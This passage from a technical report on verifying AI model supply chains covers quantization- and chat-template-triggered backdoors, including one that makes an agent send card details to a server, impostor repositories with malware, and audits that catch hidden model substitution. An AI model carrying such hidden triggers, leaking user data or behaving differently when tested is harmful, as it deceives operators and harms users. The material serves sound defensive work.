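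Deliberately chosen edits can do more harm than random ones, which do little. In one demonstration, Liu and Tsai made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", using edits that were all below the limit. Chen, Zhang and colleagues planted hidden behavior in models, with little loss of accuracy, by influencing only which way the quantization program rounds (*Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization*, 2025).

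Exact equality leaves no such margin to hide in.

Recomputing a random sample of blocks is no substitute for repeating the whole conversion either, because the sample can miss small alterations. A model with seven billion weights has about 27 million blocks of 256 weights. If an attacker altered *m* of *N* blocks, a checker who recomputes *k* blocks finds at least one altered block with a probability of roughly 1 − (1 − *m*/*N*)^*k*. To have a 95% chance of finding one of 100 altered blocks, the checker must recompute about 800,000 blocks. If only one block was altered, the checker must recompute 95% of the file.

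If nobody can repeat the conversion, secure hardware offers another way to verify the copy. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol in which a protected part of a processor loads the source weights, quantizes them, and signs a statement, called an attestation, that links the hash of the source to the hash of the copy. This also works for secret weights. The user has to trust the hardware's manufacturer instead of the converter, and know that the program inside the protected area is sound.

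### Source weights that turn harmful when quantized

Re-derivation and attestation do not check whether the source weights are safe. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can prepare full-precision weights that behave normally in tests but produce a harmful model once somebody quantizes them to GGUF. The attack works because quantization discards information, so models that behave differently at full precision can become identical when quantized. In the experiments, the harmful behavior included writing insecure code and refusing harmless requests.

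The person who quantizes such a model may be honest. Anyone who repeats the conversion will get the same harmful file with the same hash, and if the attacker is the developer, the signature on the source weights will be valid too. *ReQOR* (2026), a study of possible defenses, notes that these backdoors need no special phrase in the user's input, because quantization activates them.

It is hard to say how likely such an attack is in practice. Liu and Tsai ran the published attack code on a small model and did not get a working attack, although they describe the attempt as preliminary. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues had more success with two translation models in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026). The models showed none of the planted errors at full precision, but confused friend and foe in up to 85% of cases after quantization. The test messages were synthetic,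 which may have made the attack easier.

Dardini and colleagues conclude that organizations must test the final copy. An organization that approves a model at 16 bits but runs it at 4 bits has not tested the version its users receive. The advice is sound even for organizations that don't expect an attack. Patodiya's broken files would have failed such a test within a minute.

### One hostile alarm in 51

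Inside a company, the more common problem is too many false alarms. Suppose Northgate's engineers convert Claims Assistant 1.2.0 fifty times a year, for instance to fit new hardware or use a newer release of llama.cpp, and an attacker swaps the model once. If the checking program has only the original hashes, all 51 new files will trigger an alarm, but only one of those alarms, about 2%, will be for an attack.

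If each alarm takes three hours to investigate, Northgate spends 153 hours a year finding one attack. People who have seen forty harmless alarms will probably stop looking closely. If they investigate a random fifth of the alarms, they have an 80% chance of missing the attack.

Looser comparisons would reduce the number of alarms at the price of letting some tampering through. Recording each conversion doesn't have that drawback. Northgate's conversion job first checks the source files against the record for version 1.2.0, then converts them, and finally writes an entry for the copy. Someone tests the copy and signs the entry before the copy goes into production. An entry could look like this, with made-up hash values:

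| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Copy | Claims Assistant 1.2.0, 4-bit GGUF, SHA-256 b64f02d9… |
| Largely derived from | Claims Assistant 1.2.0, 8c41d7e2… |
| Recipe | Q4_K_M, with the number type of every table in an attached list |
| Importance matrix | SHA-256 3ae7910b… |
| Other files | Tokenizer and chat template as in the manifest of 8c41d7e2… |
| Build environment | llama.cpp b10603, x86, compiler version, floating-point contraction off |
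| Tests | Safety and quality tests repeated on the 4-bit copy |

The checking program now compares the file in production with b64f02d9… and finds a match. A legitimate conversion raises an alarm only if somebody forgot to record it.

| Honest conversions recorded | Alarms per year | Share that are hostile |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 50 | 51 | 2% |
| 45 of 50 | 6 | 17% |
| 49 of 50 | 2 | 50% |
| 50 of 50 | 1 | 100% |

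Even a few forgotten entries considerably reduce the share of alarms that are real, so the conversion job should write each entry automatically instead of relying on the engineer. It must do this only for files it has just produced from approved sources, so that it never records a swapped file as approved.

An attacker who controls the conversion job could still produce a hostile copy and record it as an honest one. Northgate can guard against this by repeating some conversions on a second machine that different people administer. Northgate can do this more easily than an outsider because it has the importance matrix and build settings on file.

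## What a matching hash does not show

If Northgate records every conversion, its checking program will report a match almost every time, and people will soon read "match" as "safe". That reading depends on four premises:

1. The files were safe when the organization recorded their hash values.
2. Nobody has altered the record since.
3. The hash values cover everything that shapes the system's answers.
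4. The checking program compared the right files with the record and reported the true result.

An unsafe system can produce a match if the record or the comparison is untrustworthy, or if the approved files were unsafe in the first place. Good engineering can make the record and the comparison trustworthy, but no comparison can show that the approved files were safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an approved model has a 1% chance of containing a harmful flaw that the tests missed, and that there is a 2% chance that somebody has since swapped it for a harmful one. Before the check, the chance that the model in production is harmful is 1 − 0.99 × 0.98, or about 3%. A match rules out the swap and reduces the chance to 1%. It stays at 1% after a thousand more matches, because a flawed file also matches its own hash.

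### Backdoors that were there at approval

A backdoor is hidden behavior activated by a certain trigger in the input. If a model already has one when the organization records its hashes, the backdoored file becomes the reference and will match until someone changes it.

Testing a model before approving it may do little to reveal a backdoor. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) took eighteen models from seven families, with between 1 and 72 billion weights, and changed only the chat template, not the weights. They added fewer than ten lines that insert an instruction to the model whenever a chosen phrase appears in the user's message. Each model then answered 500 factual questions under each of four conditions. With the original template and no trigger phrase, the models averaged 89.6% correct. Adding only the phrase, or altering only the template,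 changed this by an average of 1.7 percentage points. With both, accuracy fell to 14.8%.

The wrong answers were fluent and plausible. When asked what career Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him, one model answered doctor, but the correct answer was priest. Without the trigger phrase, the altered template produces exactly the same text as the original, so a test that doesn't include the phrase cannot reveal the backdoor.

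Three of the models also ran on four serving programs, and the attack worked about equally well on all four, because each program applies the template before the model receives any text. Fogel and colleagues also tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. In all four runs with the trigger, a web-browsing agent completed the purchase normally but also sent the customer's card details to the researchers' server. It did not send them in any of the three runs without the trigger. That trial was small, but the researchers also did 2,268 runs on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks. The triggered attack succeeded there in 19% of cases with Qwen3-8B, 61% with Mistral-8B and 69% with GPT-OSS-20B, and a defense against malicious instructions in emails and web pages made no measurable difference. On a second benchmark, another defense cut the attack's success rate with Mistral-8B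 from 83% to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its ordinary tasks.

Attackers have already used altered templates outside the laboratory, in the Mir2k models that Düzgün found. There, as with any GGUF file, comparing hashes reveals the change only to someone who recorded the file's hash before it was altered.

A chat template is readable text. Fogel and colleagues recommend extracting it from the GGUF file and comparing it line by line with the developer's published version. They consider this impractical at scale because many companies customize their templates for good reasons, and every customization would show up as a difference. But a company that approves a few models a year can have someone read each difference. Even a hub may have relatively few templates to review. In April 2026, the 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face contained only 3,130 distinct templates, so reviewers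 could examine each one once and keep a list of their hashes. When the researchers uploaded an altered model, Hugging Face's scanners raised no flags, because the scanners look for malware and unsafe file formats and the template contained only ordinary template commands.

Reading a model's files does not help find a backdoor in its weights. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, acknowledge that integrity checks cannot rule out such backdoors and that static analysis, which examines a file without running it, cannot fully detect them. Testing the model on more varied inputs improves the chance of triggering the backdoor. Beyond that, an organization has to rely on what it knows about the model's origin.

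### Impostor repositories

Sometimes the approved model doesn't come from the developer whose name it carries. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. On 7 May, HiddenLayer identified malicious code in a copycat repository under the account name "Open-OSS" (The Hacker News, 2026). The repository's copied description linked to OpenAI's real documentation but added an instruction to run a program from the repository. On Windows, that program installed software that stole passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets.

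The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns that looked automatically generated. HiddenLayer also found a nearly identical program in six repositories under another account. The repositories' names referred to well-known model families such as Qwen and DeepSeek.

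A second campaign imitated small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reports that Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories under seven Hugging Face accounts. The attacker relied on a setting that lets a model's own Python code run when the model loads. The most popular repository, with 28,412 downloads by 28 October, contained only a script that installed a cryptocurrency miner. Hugging Face's automatic scans did not detect it. Within days of the first takedown, 19 new repositories appeared.

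A company that approved this repository would have kept getting matching hashes while its servers mined cryptocurrency for somebody else. Pluto Security itself warns that download counts are not evidence of how many companies did this.

A company should take its reference hashes from the real developer, not from its own first download. If the developer signs its releases and the company knows which signer to expect, an impostor's release will fail the check. But the company has to compare the whole list of files, because an impostor can put a malicious program next to a copy of the genuine weights, and the weight files will still match the developer's hashes.

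Without a signed manifest, the company can at least follow the link from the developer's website to the repository. A link from the repository to the developer's website doesn't show that the repository is genuine, since the fake Privacy Filter had one.

### Recording how a model was made

A genuine developer with a valid signature may still have trained on poisoned data or on a machine that an intruder controlled. The strongest answer to this problem is to record how a model came about as well as what its files contain. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, built a training platform at Ghent University that does this automatically:

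1. An engineer submits a model, a dataset and the training settings through a restricted interface. The engineer cannot run other code on the platform's machines.
2. The platform assigns the job to a worker, which downloads these inputs and runs an approved training program in an isolated container.
3. The worker records the settings, the container image and the computing resources used.
4. After training, the worker computes SHA-256 values for the dataset, the finished model, the performance figures and the logs, and lists them in a signed in-toto statement.
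5. The worker generates an AI SBOM in the CycloneDX format, signs it, and uploads everything to storage that only the platform can write to.
6. Anyone with the platform's public key can check the signatures and compare a file with its recorded hash.

Unlike an ordinary model description, the record is written by the platform rather than by the developer whose claims are in question. This arrangement limits developers, because the platform supports only certain kinds of TensorFlow training on tables and images, and a custom script would first need vetting.

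Producing the record took about 0.4 seconds, whether training lasted 13 seconds or almost four minutes. The test varied training time but not file size, so it gives little evidence of how long the record would take for large language models, for which hashing alone takes minutes. Nothing in the method prevents its use on them, but Vandendriessche and colleagues describe the platform as a proof of concept.

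A poisoned dataset in the correct format would still pass the platform's checks, and the platform would record its hash and sign the result. The record is still useful because, if someone later discovers that the dataset was poisoned, a company can look up its hash and find every model trained on it.

### A gate that checks the claims

A record of training only protects production if somebody checks it before the model gets there. Tan and colleagues propose doing so at a gate, the point at which an organization admits a model for fine-tuning or deployment. The developer makes six kinds of signed claims about training: the data, the code, the software environment, the settings, the hardware, and the run itself with its times, logs and output hashes. Each claim includes the hash of the model file, so nobody can attach an honest model's claims to a different file. The gate then works as follows:

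1. It checks the file formats and refuses those that can run code when a program loads them.
2. It verifies the signatures and the training claims, if there are any.
3. It scans the files and accompanying software packages for known problems.
4. If the organization runs security monitoring, the gate can also take in its findings, such as an attempt by the model's loading code to contact an unknown server.
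5. It allows the model, blocks it or puts it in quarantine, and writes down the reasons.

In their example, a team downloads a model that has no signer's identity and is in a format that can run code. The gate quarantines the model and lists what is missing, and a person decides what to do. The gate would probably have quarantined the fake Qwen repositories too, since they offered unsigned code from unknown accounts.

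The proposal has no results yet. Tan and colleagues plan to measure how many attacks the gate stops and how many harmless models it quarantines. Whether anyone uses the gate may depend on the second number, because most models on public hubs come without signed training claims. If the gate quarantines nearly everything, people will get used to approving models without checking them.

### Why nobody can repeat the training to check

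For compiled programs and some quantized copies, a skeptic can repeat the work and compare hashes. This usually isn't possible for training, partly because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. From left to right, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00, adds the last number, and rounds to 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008 and then 1.008, which rounds to 1.01.

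A graphics processor adds many values in parallel, in an order that can vary from run to run. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that the resulting differences compound over millions of training steps, and that the training software may also use different methods for the same calculation. Two runs of the same procedure on the same machines therefore produce different weights. Engineers can sometimes make a small run repeat exactly by fixing the random seeds, the hardware and the order of calculation, but outsiders can't count on this for a large model.

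Cesarano and Monperrus describe an attacker who takes over a developer's training machines and produces a backdoored checkpoint, with valid signatures throughout. An auditor repeats the training on clean machines and gets a different hash. The auditor would also have got a different hash if the original had been honest, so the mismatch does not show whether the checkpoint was backdoored.

In their view, signed build records therefore only move trust from the file to whoever signs the record. They cite LiteLLM, a software package for calling AI models. In early 2026, attackers compromised its automated build pipeline and used it to publish a malicious version. Such a pipeline gives valid signatures to whatever it produces.

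This objection is sound, but moving trust can still be worthwhile. A company is better off having to trust one well-guarded training platform than every engineer and machine involved. Cesarano and Monperrus also suggest shrinking the part that needs trust. Preparing the data, saving the files and quantizing them are usually repeatable, so a second party can repeat those steps and compare hashes, and only the training step has to rest on a signed statement.

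They also mention checking whether a repeated run falls within the range that honest runs produce. The differences between random seeds in Cao and colleagues' experiments suggest that this range may be wide. A model with a backdoor that leaves ordinary answers unchanged would still fall within the range unless the tests included the trigger.

### When the record itself is wrong

The second premise, that the stored hash has not been altered, is easier to secure. Accidental damage to a stored hash causes a false alarm rather than a false match, because the damaged value has practically no chance of equaling the hash of another file. A false match happens only if a person or program rewrites the record to fit the files. Signatures and separate administrators for the files and the record prevent most such rewrites, as does a pipeline that compares the hashes before overwriting the stored one.

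AIBoMGen signs everything with a single pair of keys, so anyone who stole the signing key could issue valid records for models that the platform never trained. Vandendriessche and colleagues recommend replacing the key regularly and keeping it in a hardware security module, a device that signs data without revealing the key. They also suggest separate keys for each organization or project, which would limit the damage from one theft. An organization can protect itself further by giving an outside auditor a copy of its hash values on the day of approval.

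### What lies outside the hash

The files of a model determine only part of what users see. A complete manifest of the model's folder leaves out several other influences.

| What shapes the answers | In the manifest of the model's folder? | What else to record |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, configuration, tokenizer, chat template | Yes | Nothing |
| Code shipped with the model | Yes, but not what the code downloads | Which network connections it may open |
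| An adapter in another folder | No | Its hash value |
| System prompt | No | The hash value of its text |
| The program that builds prompts and edits answers | No | The hash values of its code and settings |
| Documents that the system searches | No | A dated snapshot |
| Serving software and graphics drivers | No | Their versions, or the hash value of the container image |

A hash of only the weights also doesn't cover the configuration file, which can pose a security risk too. In June 2026, Pluto Security disclosed a flaw in Hugging Face's Transformers library that let a malicious configuration file run code during an ordinary loading command. According to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026), this worked even when users had switched off the setting that allows a model's own code to run.

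Some models need that setting because they include their own Python code. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, call the execution of untrusted code during model loading a critical concern on several model hubs. Hashing the code helps only if the hashed files contain all the code that will run. The program in the fake Privacy Filter fetched its commands from a public web page, so the attacker could replace the malware without changing the repository, and every file's hash would still have matched.

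Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, tested what happens when an organization signs the model but not the text files and scripts around it. They altered a wrapper (the program that builds the prompt and formats the answer) and its settings file. The wrapper changed the model's answers only if both files contained matching parts, which made the alteration hard to spot in either file alone. For ethical reasons, they made only harmless changes to the answers, such as adding a visible banner.

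Arif and colleagues tested an attack in which the wrapper around a model changes its answers. Across the five models in their main test, the changed answers reached the user in 91% to 100% of cases with no defense, and in 75% to 82% when signatures covered the model but not the wrapper and its settings. The drop is puzzling, since a signature cannot stop a change in files it doesn't cover. Arif and colleagues attribute rates below 100% to how the tests displayed, parsed and filtered the answers, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The attack also requires someone to put a secret key in the environment where the wrapper runs. But the basic finding, that signing the model alone does not prevent the attack, does not depend on these details. The wrapper could also alter the answers of GPT-5.4-mini, a closed model among the five.

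Arif and colleagues concede that signing the full bundle, including the wrapper and settings, blocks the attack by construction, provided someone checks the signature. Their proposed defense is a hash comparison that prevents a wrapper from running if its hash differs from a trusted one, ignoring harmless changes in spacing. Their study therefore supports hashing more files.

The system prompt is harder to cover because it is in no model file. It contains the operator's standing instructions, which the application sends to the model with each user's message. A colleague who edits one sentence of it can change how the model responds to every customer, and all of the model's hashes will still match. Fogel and colleagues found that adding safety instructions to both the system prompt and the chat template raised the rate at which models refused malicious requests by 12.5% on average, and the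 models still answered all the harmless ones.

Several influences other than the model itself often change at once. Cesarano and Monperrus describe a system whose answers get worse during two weeks in which its operators reindexed the documents, tightened a content filter and edited the system prompt. The usual dashboards show nothing wrong, because they measure speed and error messages. If the model's hash still matched, the operators would at least know to look elsewhere for the cause.

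Cesarano and Monperrus argue that AI systems need something like a lockfile, the file in which ordinary software projects list the exact version of every component. Northgate could write one for its claims service, listing the model's hash, 8c41d7e2…, and the additional items from the table. Any change to the list would require a new approval. If the system prompt includes the date or the customer's name, Northgate should hash the fixed text before the application fills in these details. Otherwise, the hash will change whenever they do.

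A lockfile works only for components that Northgate controls, not for another company's model that the service calls over the internet.

### Who does the comparing

The last premise is that the comparison took place. HiddenLayer found that the fake Privacy Filter's program contained a function whose name suggested a checksum test, but the function compared nothing. It turned off the security checks on its web connection, fetched the attacker's command and ran it, and hid any errors. The name might have reassured a user who skimmed the code.

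An organization should therefore get its checking program from a separate source, never from the model's own package. It should run the program before any of the model's code and log the files the program read, the hashes it computed and the record it compared them with. A second person can then expose a false report by copying the same files to another machine and repeating the comparison, which takes minutes.

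## Checking the model that is running, including models behind an API

If the second person also gets a match, Northgate knows which files the checking program read from the serving machine's disk. But customers get their answers from copies of the weights in the memory of graphics processors (GPUs), and other software decides which model handles each request. A hash comparison cannot guarantee that the checked file, the weights in memory and the model that answers are all the same model. Somebody could replace the file after the check, a program could alter the weights in memory, or a routing rule could send one request in ten to a machine that nobody has checked.

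### Between the check and the use

Security engineers distinguish the time of check from the time of use, because a check can't detect changes made afterward. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) explains that this gap arises for AI models because the CPU hashes the files before the weights move to the GPU, which does most of the computing. An attacker with access to GPU memory, or to the connection between the CPU and GPU, could alter the weights after they pass the check.

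Part of the gap is easy to close. The sample code by Spoczynski and Melara reads the model file twice, once to hash it and once to load it, which leaves time for someone to swap the file between reads. Northgate's program could read each weight file once, hash the copy in ordinary memory and pass that copy to the GPU. Its largest file is 3.9 GB, so this takes little memory.

Changes to the weights in GPU memory are harder to detect, but it helps that the weights normally stay constant. According to *CloakLM* (2026), they are loaded into GPU memory when the service starts, remain there while it runs, and never change as the model answers requests. Their hash should therefore stay the same, and a program could detect any alteration by recomputing it.

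*SILK* (2026) proposes checking the weights whenever the chip reads them. The design stores small check codes in the lowest bits of quantized weights, where rounding leaves some freedom. In a test that read all the weights of a half-billion-parameter model, the checks added 0.41% to the execution time. The design needs extra circuits, so a company cannot add it to GPUs it already owns. It also changes some stored bits, so the protected copy would need its own hash in the record.

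### How long hashing takes

Estimates for hashing a 100 GB model on a CPU differ widely. Spoczynski and Melara put it at several minutes, but they also estimate 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models of 50 GB each, or only 36 to 72 seconds per 100 GB. The choice of algorithm may explain much of the difference. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports times of up to 26 seconds for an 8.6 GB model, depending on the algorithm. At that slowest speed, 100 GB would take five minutes. SHA-256 is faster because modern CPUs have special instructions for it, and should take about a minute if the disks can keep up.

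A minute of hashing hardly matters for a server that runs for weeks, but it slows a service that starts extra machines whenever traffic rises, because each new machine must hash the same 100 GB before it can handle requests. Some systems also send weights straight from storage to the GPU, and a CPU cannot hash data that bypasses it. Gan and Ghodsi worry that such problems force users to choose between speed and security. A team that chooses speed may skip the check, or hash the model once and store the result. Spoczynski and Melara warn that a stored result becomes outdated if somebody changes the model afterwards.

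### Hashing on the GPU

A GPU performs thousands of small calculations at once, so it can hash many slices of a model together. Gan and Ghodsi's Sentry software for NVIDIA GPUs cuts the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes them, and combines the hashes in pairs until one, the Merkle root, remains. An 8.6 GB model has about a million blocks, so the combining takes about twenty rounds.

PyTorch, the software that loads the model, scatters the model's layers across GPU memory. One version of Sentry first copies them into a single area, which doubles the memory needed. Another reads the layers where they are and needs only 54 MB of extra memory for the 8.6 GB model.

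On a workstation GPU, the second version was between 11 and 269 times as fast as the CPU. The highest figure is for SHA3, partly because the CPU computes that algorithm slowly. The best SHA-256 result, on a data-center GPU, was about 52 times as fast. Four types of GPU computed identical values, so a company can record a value on one type and check it on another.

Sentry's value, like other hashes made from slices, needs its own entry in the record, with the block size and the Sentry version. If the serving program lowers the precision of the weights while loading them, the entry must cover the converted weights. The chat template still needs an ordinary file hash.

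Gan and Ghodsi tested no model larger than 8.6 GB, although the largest open models take up hundreds of gigabytes. They also assume that nobody tampers with the weights once they are on the GPU. An operator could rely less on this assumption by repeating the calculation every hour, though each repeat would briefly slow users' requests.

Spoczynski and Melara wrote similar programs for Intel GPUs and connected them to PyTorch. They say this cuts the time for a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds. Moving the weights alone takes about three seconds at the 32 GB per second they give for the connection to the GPU. When they published, two parts of their design were waiting for new hardware: a signed statement from the processor that the check took place, and protection of the check against tampering. Both depended on TDX Connect, an Intel technology that extends the CPU's protected area to the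 GPU.

### Hardware attestation, step by step

Hardware attestation can vouch for a running model as well as for a conversion. The serving software runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose memory the machine's operator can neither read nor alter. Companies can already do this with NVIDIA's recent GPUs. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, ran a model with 32 billion weights this way on Microsoft's Azure cloud. A typical system works as follows:

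1. The CPU starts a virtual machine with encrypted memory and hashes its initial software. Engineers call this hash a measurement.
2. The GPU starts in its confidential mode and signs its own report. *EnclaveX* (2026) explains that certificates link the signing key to NVIDIA, so the report proves that the GPU is genuine and in the right mode. It does not identify the model.
3. A startup program inside the virtual machine hashes the weights, the tokenizer and the configuration, and compares them with the expected values. The model server starts only if they match.
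4. The CPU signs a report containing the measurement, with a key that is tied to the hardware.
5. The verifier, such as a customer's program, checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the measurement with the expected one.
6. The customer opens an encrypted connection that only the attested software can answer. Otherwise the operator could present a report from one machine and answer from another.

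Shiina and colleagues put the approved hash values inside the measured software, so approving a different model changes the measurement. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) instead describes a server that adds the hash of the loaded weights to the signed report, so the verifier can compare it with the record directly. This is more convenient for a company that often changes models, because the software's measurement stays the same.

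The attestation in Shiina and colleagues' system also covers the command that starts the server. Adding an adapter to that command would change the attested values, even though the base files still matched.

Confidential computing slows GPUs only slightly if engineers configure it well. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found that it reduced the amount of text the GPUs produced by about 1% to 3% when well configured, and by 30% to 40% with standard software settings. Both work for Confidential.ai. They did not measure startup time or test whether the protection holds against an attacker.

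### What the verifier still has to trust

Besides the hardware's manufacturer, the verifier has to trust whoever has physical access to the machine. Imamura cites an attack called TEE.fail, in which researchers extracted signing keys from current hardware with equipment costing under $1,000. Anyone with such a key can forge reports. Reports are therefore less convincing when a developer runs the model on its own machines than when the model runs at a cloud provider with no stake in the result.

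The verifier also has to know what the measured software does, because a measurement identifies a program but doesn't show that it hashes the weights it loads. If the source code is public and anyone can rebuild the program from it, experts can read the code and compute the expected measurement. If the code is secret, the verifier has to trust the developer about what the program does and what its measurement should be.

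Secret weights are less of an obstacle. The customer cannot compute their hash, but *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out that attested software can confirm that a model name always refers to the same hash. If the hash changed, the customer would know about the update even if the supplier had not announced it. Imamura suggests also running safety tests inside the protected area and linking the scores to the hash. The prototype does this for a security scan of a Python script, but not yet for a model, and a developer could run many tests and publish only the favorable results.

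Customers can use attestation only if the host supports it. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 defenses for hosted models and found that customers cannot, on their own, adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a provider. Some providers offer these protections. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service with a public list of the approved versions of the model, the serving software and the system prompt.

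### Customers with no file to hash

Other API customers, whose record lists the hash as "unknown", can check the model only by its answers. A provider could save money by sending their requests to a smaller or quantized model while charging for the advertised one. Many customers buy through relays, companies that pass requests on to the developer, and these companies have the same incentive. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) distinguishes full substitution, where another model answers every request, from mixed routing, where it answers only some.

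Comparing single answers does not work, because models usually choose each word partly at random. Cai and colleagues switched this randomness off and sent 100 prompts to several providers and to copies of the same models running on their own machines. The answers never matched exactly, probably because the providers used different hardware and software. Auditors therefore collect many answers and test whether they differ from the reference model's answers by more than chance would explain.

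One such test counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token (a word or part of a word). Suppose two answers from the reference model match at 12 of 50 positions on average, as do two answers from the API, but an answer from the reference model and one from the API match at only 9. The test computes 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If both sets of answers came from the same model, the result should be close to 0. To judge whether 6 is unusual, a program repeatedly shuffles all the answers into two random groups and recomputes the value.

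### Cai and colleagues' tests of quantized substitutes

Cai and colleagues tried several methods on a difficult case, in which the provider replaces the advertised model with an 8-bit copy.

| Method | Data collected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Train a classifier to tell the two models' texts apart | 11,000 texts per version | 49–52% correct, no better than a coin toss |
| Ask the model about itself | 500 questions per version | It often names its family or developer, but seldom gives its size or precision correctly |
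| Count agreeing tokens | Answers to 25 prompts | No better than chance once the copy gives only 20% of the answers |
| Run a standard exam, MMLU | 100 simulated runs | 78.2% for the 70-billion-weight Llama 3, 77.8% for its copy |

On smaller models, the token test detected the copy less than 20% of the time, even when the copy gave all the answers. These failures involved nearly identical models. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier told entirely different models apart with about 98% accuracy.

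Some APIs also return the probability that the model assigned to each token. Cai and colleagues consider these probabilities the strongest evidence available without special hardware, although the values vary somewhat between machines. To compare them with the reference model's, the customer needs that model's weights. In March 2025, four of the eleven providers that Cai and colleagues examined returned no probabilities.

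A dishonest provider can also recognize well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. It would then pass the test while serving ordinary users the cheaper model. Auditors should therefore use prompts that look like everyday traffic.

### API-TAIL and mixed routing

*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a more sensitive test in which the auditor sends ordinary prompts and examines only the text of the answers. The auditor must also have the weights of the advertised model, so the test works only for open-weight models.

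1. The auditor sends, for example, 200 different prompts and collects one answer to each.
2. A program runs the advertised model locally and computes how surprising each token of each answer is to it. The surprise of a token with probability p is −log p.
3. It subtracts the surprise that the model would expect on average, adds up the differences over the whole answer and divides the sum by its standard deviation. This gives the answer's score, z.
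4. It finds the temperature at which the scores of the whole batch add up to about zero. Temperature is a setting that makes a model choose unlikely words more or less often, and the auditor doesn't know which one the provider uses.
5. It counts the answers with a score above 3 and raises an alarm if there are too many.

Suppose that at every position the model gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%. A 30-token answer should then contain about three of the unlikely tokens. An answer with eight of them gets a score of about 3.04 and counts as atypical.

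To set the limit, the auditor runs the genuine model under 16 to 19 settings that an honest provider might use. The limit has to be high enough that at most 5% of audits raise an alarm under any of these settings. For longer answers from Qwen3.8-27B, the limit was five atypical answers out of 200. If another model handles 10% of requests, it writes about 20 of the 200 answers, and at least six have to look atypical to trigger the alarm.

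The researchers tried the test on 26 apparently honest endpoints (services that sell access to a model). No endpoint had false alarms in more than 6.9% of its audits. They then mixed in answers from other models. The table shows the chance of detecting a provider that sends 10% of requests to a substitute model, with the provider's default settings and answers of up to 400 tokens.

| Advertised model | Substitute | 100 requests | 200 requests | 400 requests |
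|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 88% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from a third party | 41% | 69% | 93% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a relative that needs less computing | 98% | 100% | 100% |

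An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one GPU, so even a small company could run one every week.

The fourth row shows a serious gap. The test detected the version from the developer's platform at most 7% of the time, even when the previous release gave a quarter of the answers. Using 200 requests with a fixed temperature and answers of at most 30 tokens gave a 42% chance of detecting it at the 10% rate, so an auditor should try both kinds of request.

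The test also misses many quantized copies. The alarm rate was at most 0.3% for three endpoints that offered Qwen3.8-27B with 4-bit weights, so a provider that promised full precision but used 4 bits could probably pass. The 4-bit Gemma endpoints also passed nearly every audit with short answers, but they triggered alarms in 2% to 53% of audits with longer ones.

### Why honest providers set off alarms

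Two providers can run identical weights and produce noticeably different text. They may use different temperatures, system prompts or serving software, or only one may exclude the least likely words, and these choices are often undocumented. A test built for one combination of settings will wrongly report a different model when the same weights run under any other.

Qwen's developer, for example, apparently applies a presence penalty on its own platform, which makes the model less likely to reuse words. When the researchers did not count such penalties among the honest settings, the test flagged the developer's genuine model in up to 26.9% of audits. Including them reduced this to at most 3.5%. Repeating the audit would not have exposed the mistake, because the penalty affects every batch of answers.

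Allowing for more of the settings an honest provider might use makes small substitutions harder to detect. With the same range of settings and 200 requests, the token-agreement test never detected the main substitutes at a rate of 10%.

One provider openly adds its own system prompt to each request. The test raised an alarm in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones. These are false alarms if the customer only wants to know whether the weights have changed. But the extra prompt changes the system the customer approved, so the customer may still want to know about it. Providers could avoid this ambiguity by publishing their settings.

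### When the customer has no weights either

A customer who buys access to a closed model through a relay can use the developer's official API as the reference. *KBF* (2026) describes a test that does this with questions at the edge of what a model knows, where models tend to differ. The test detected all 155 substitutions across 16 endpoints and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. With so few comparisons, the result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 17%.

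*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) instead uses requests for random choices, which models answer with characteristic biases. The auditor sends a few requests to estimate how many the full audit will need, and can then estimate what share of traffic goes to another model. These requests look unusual, so a dishonest relay might learn to recognize them.

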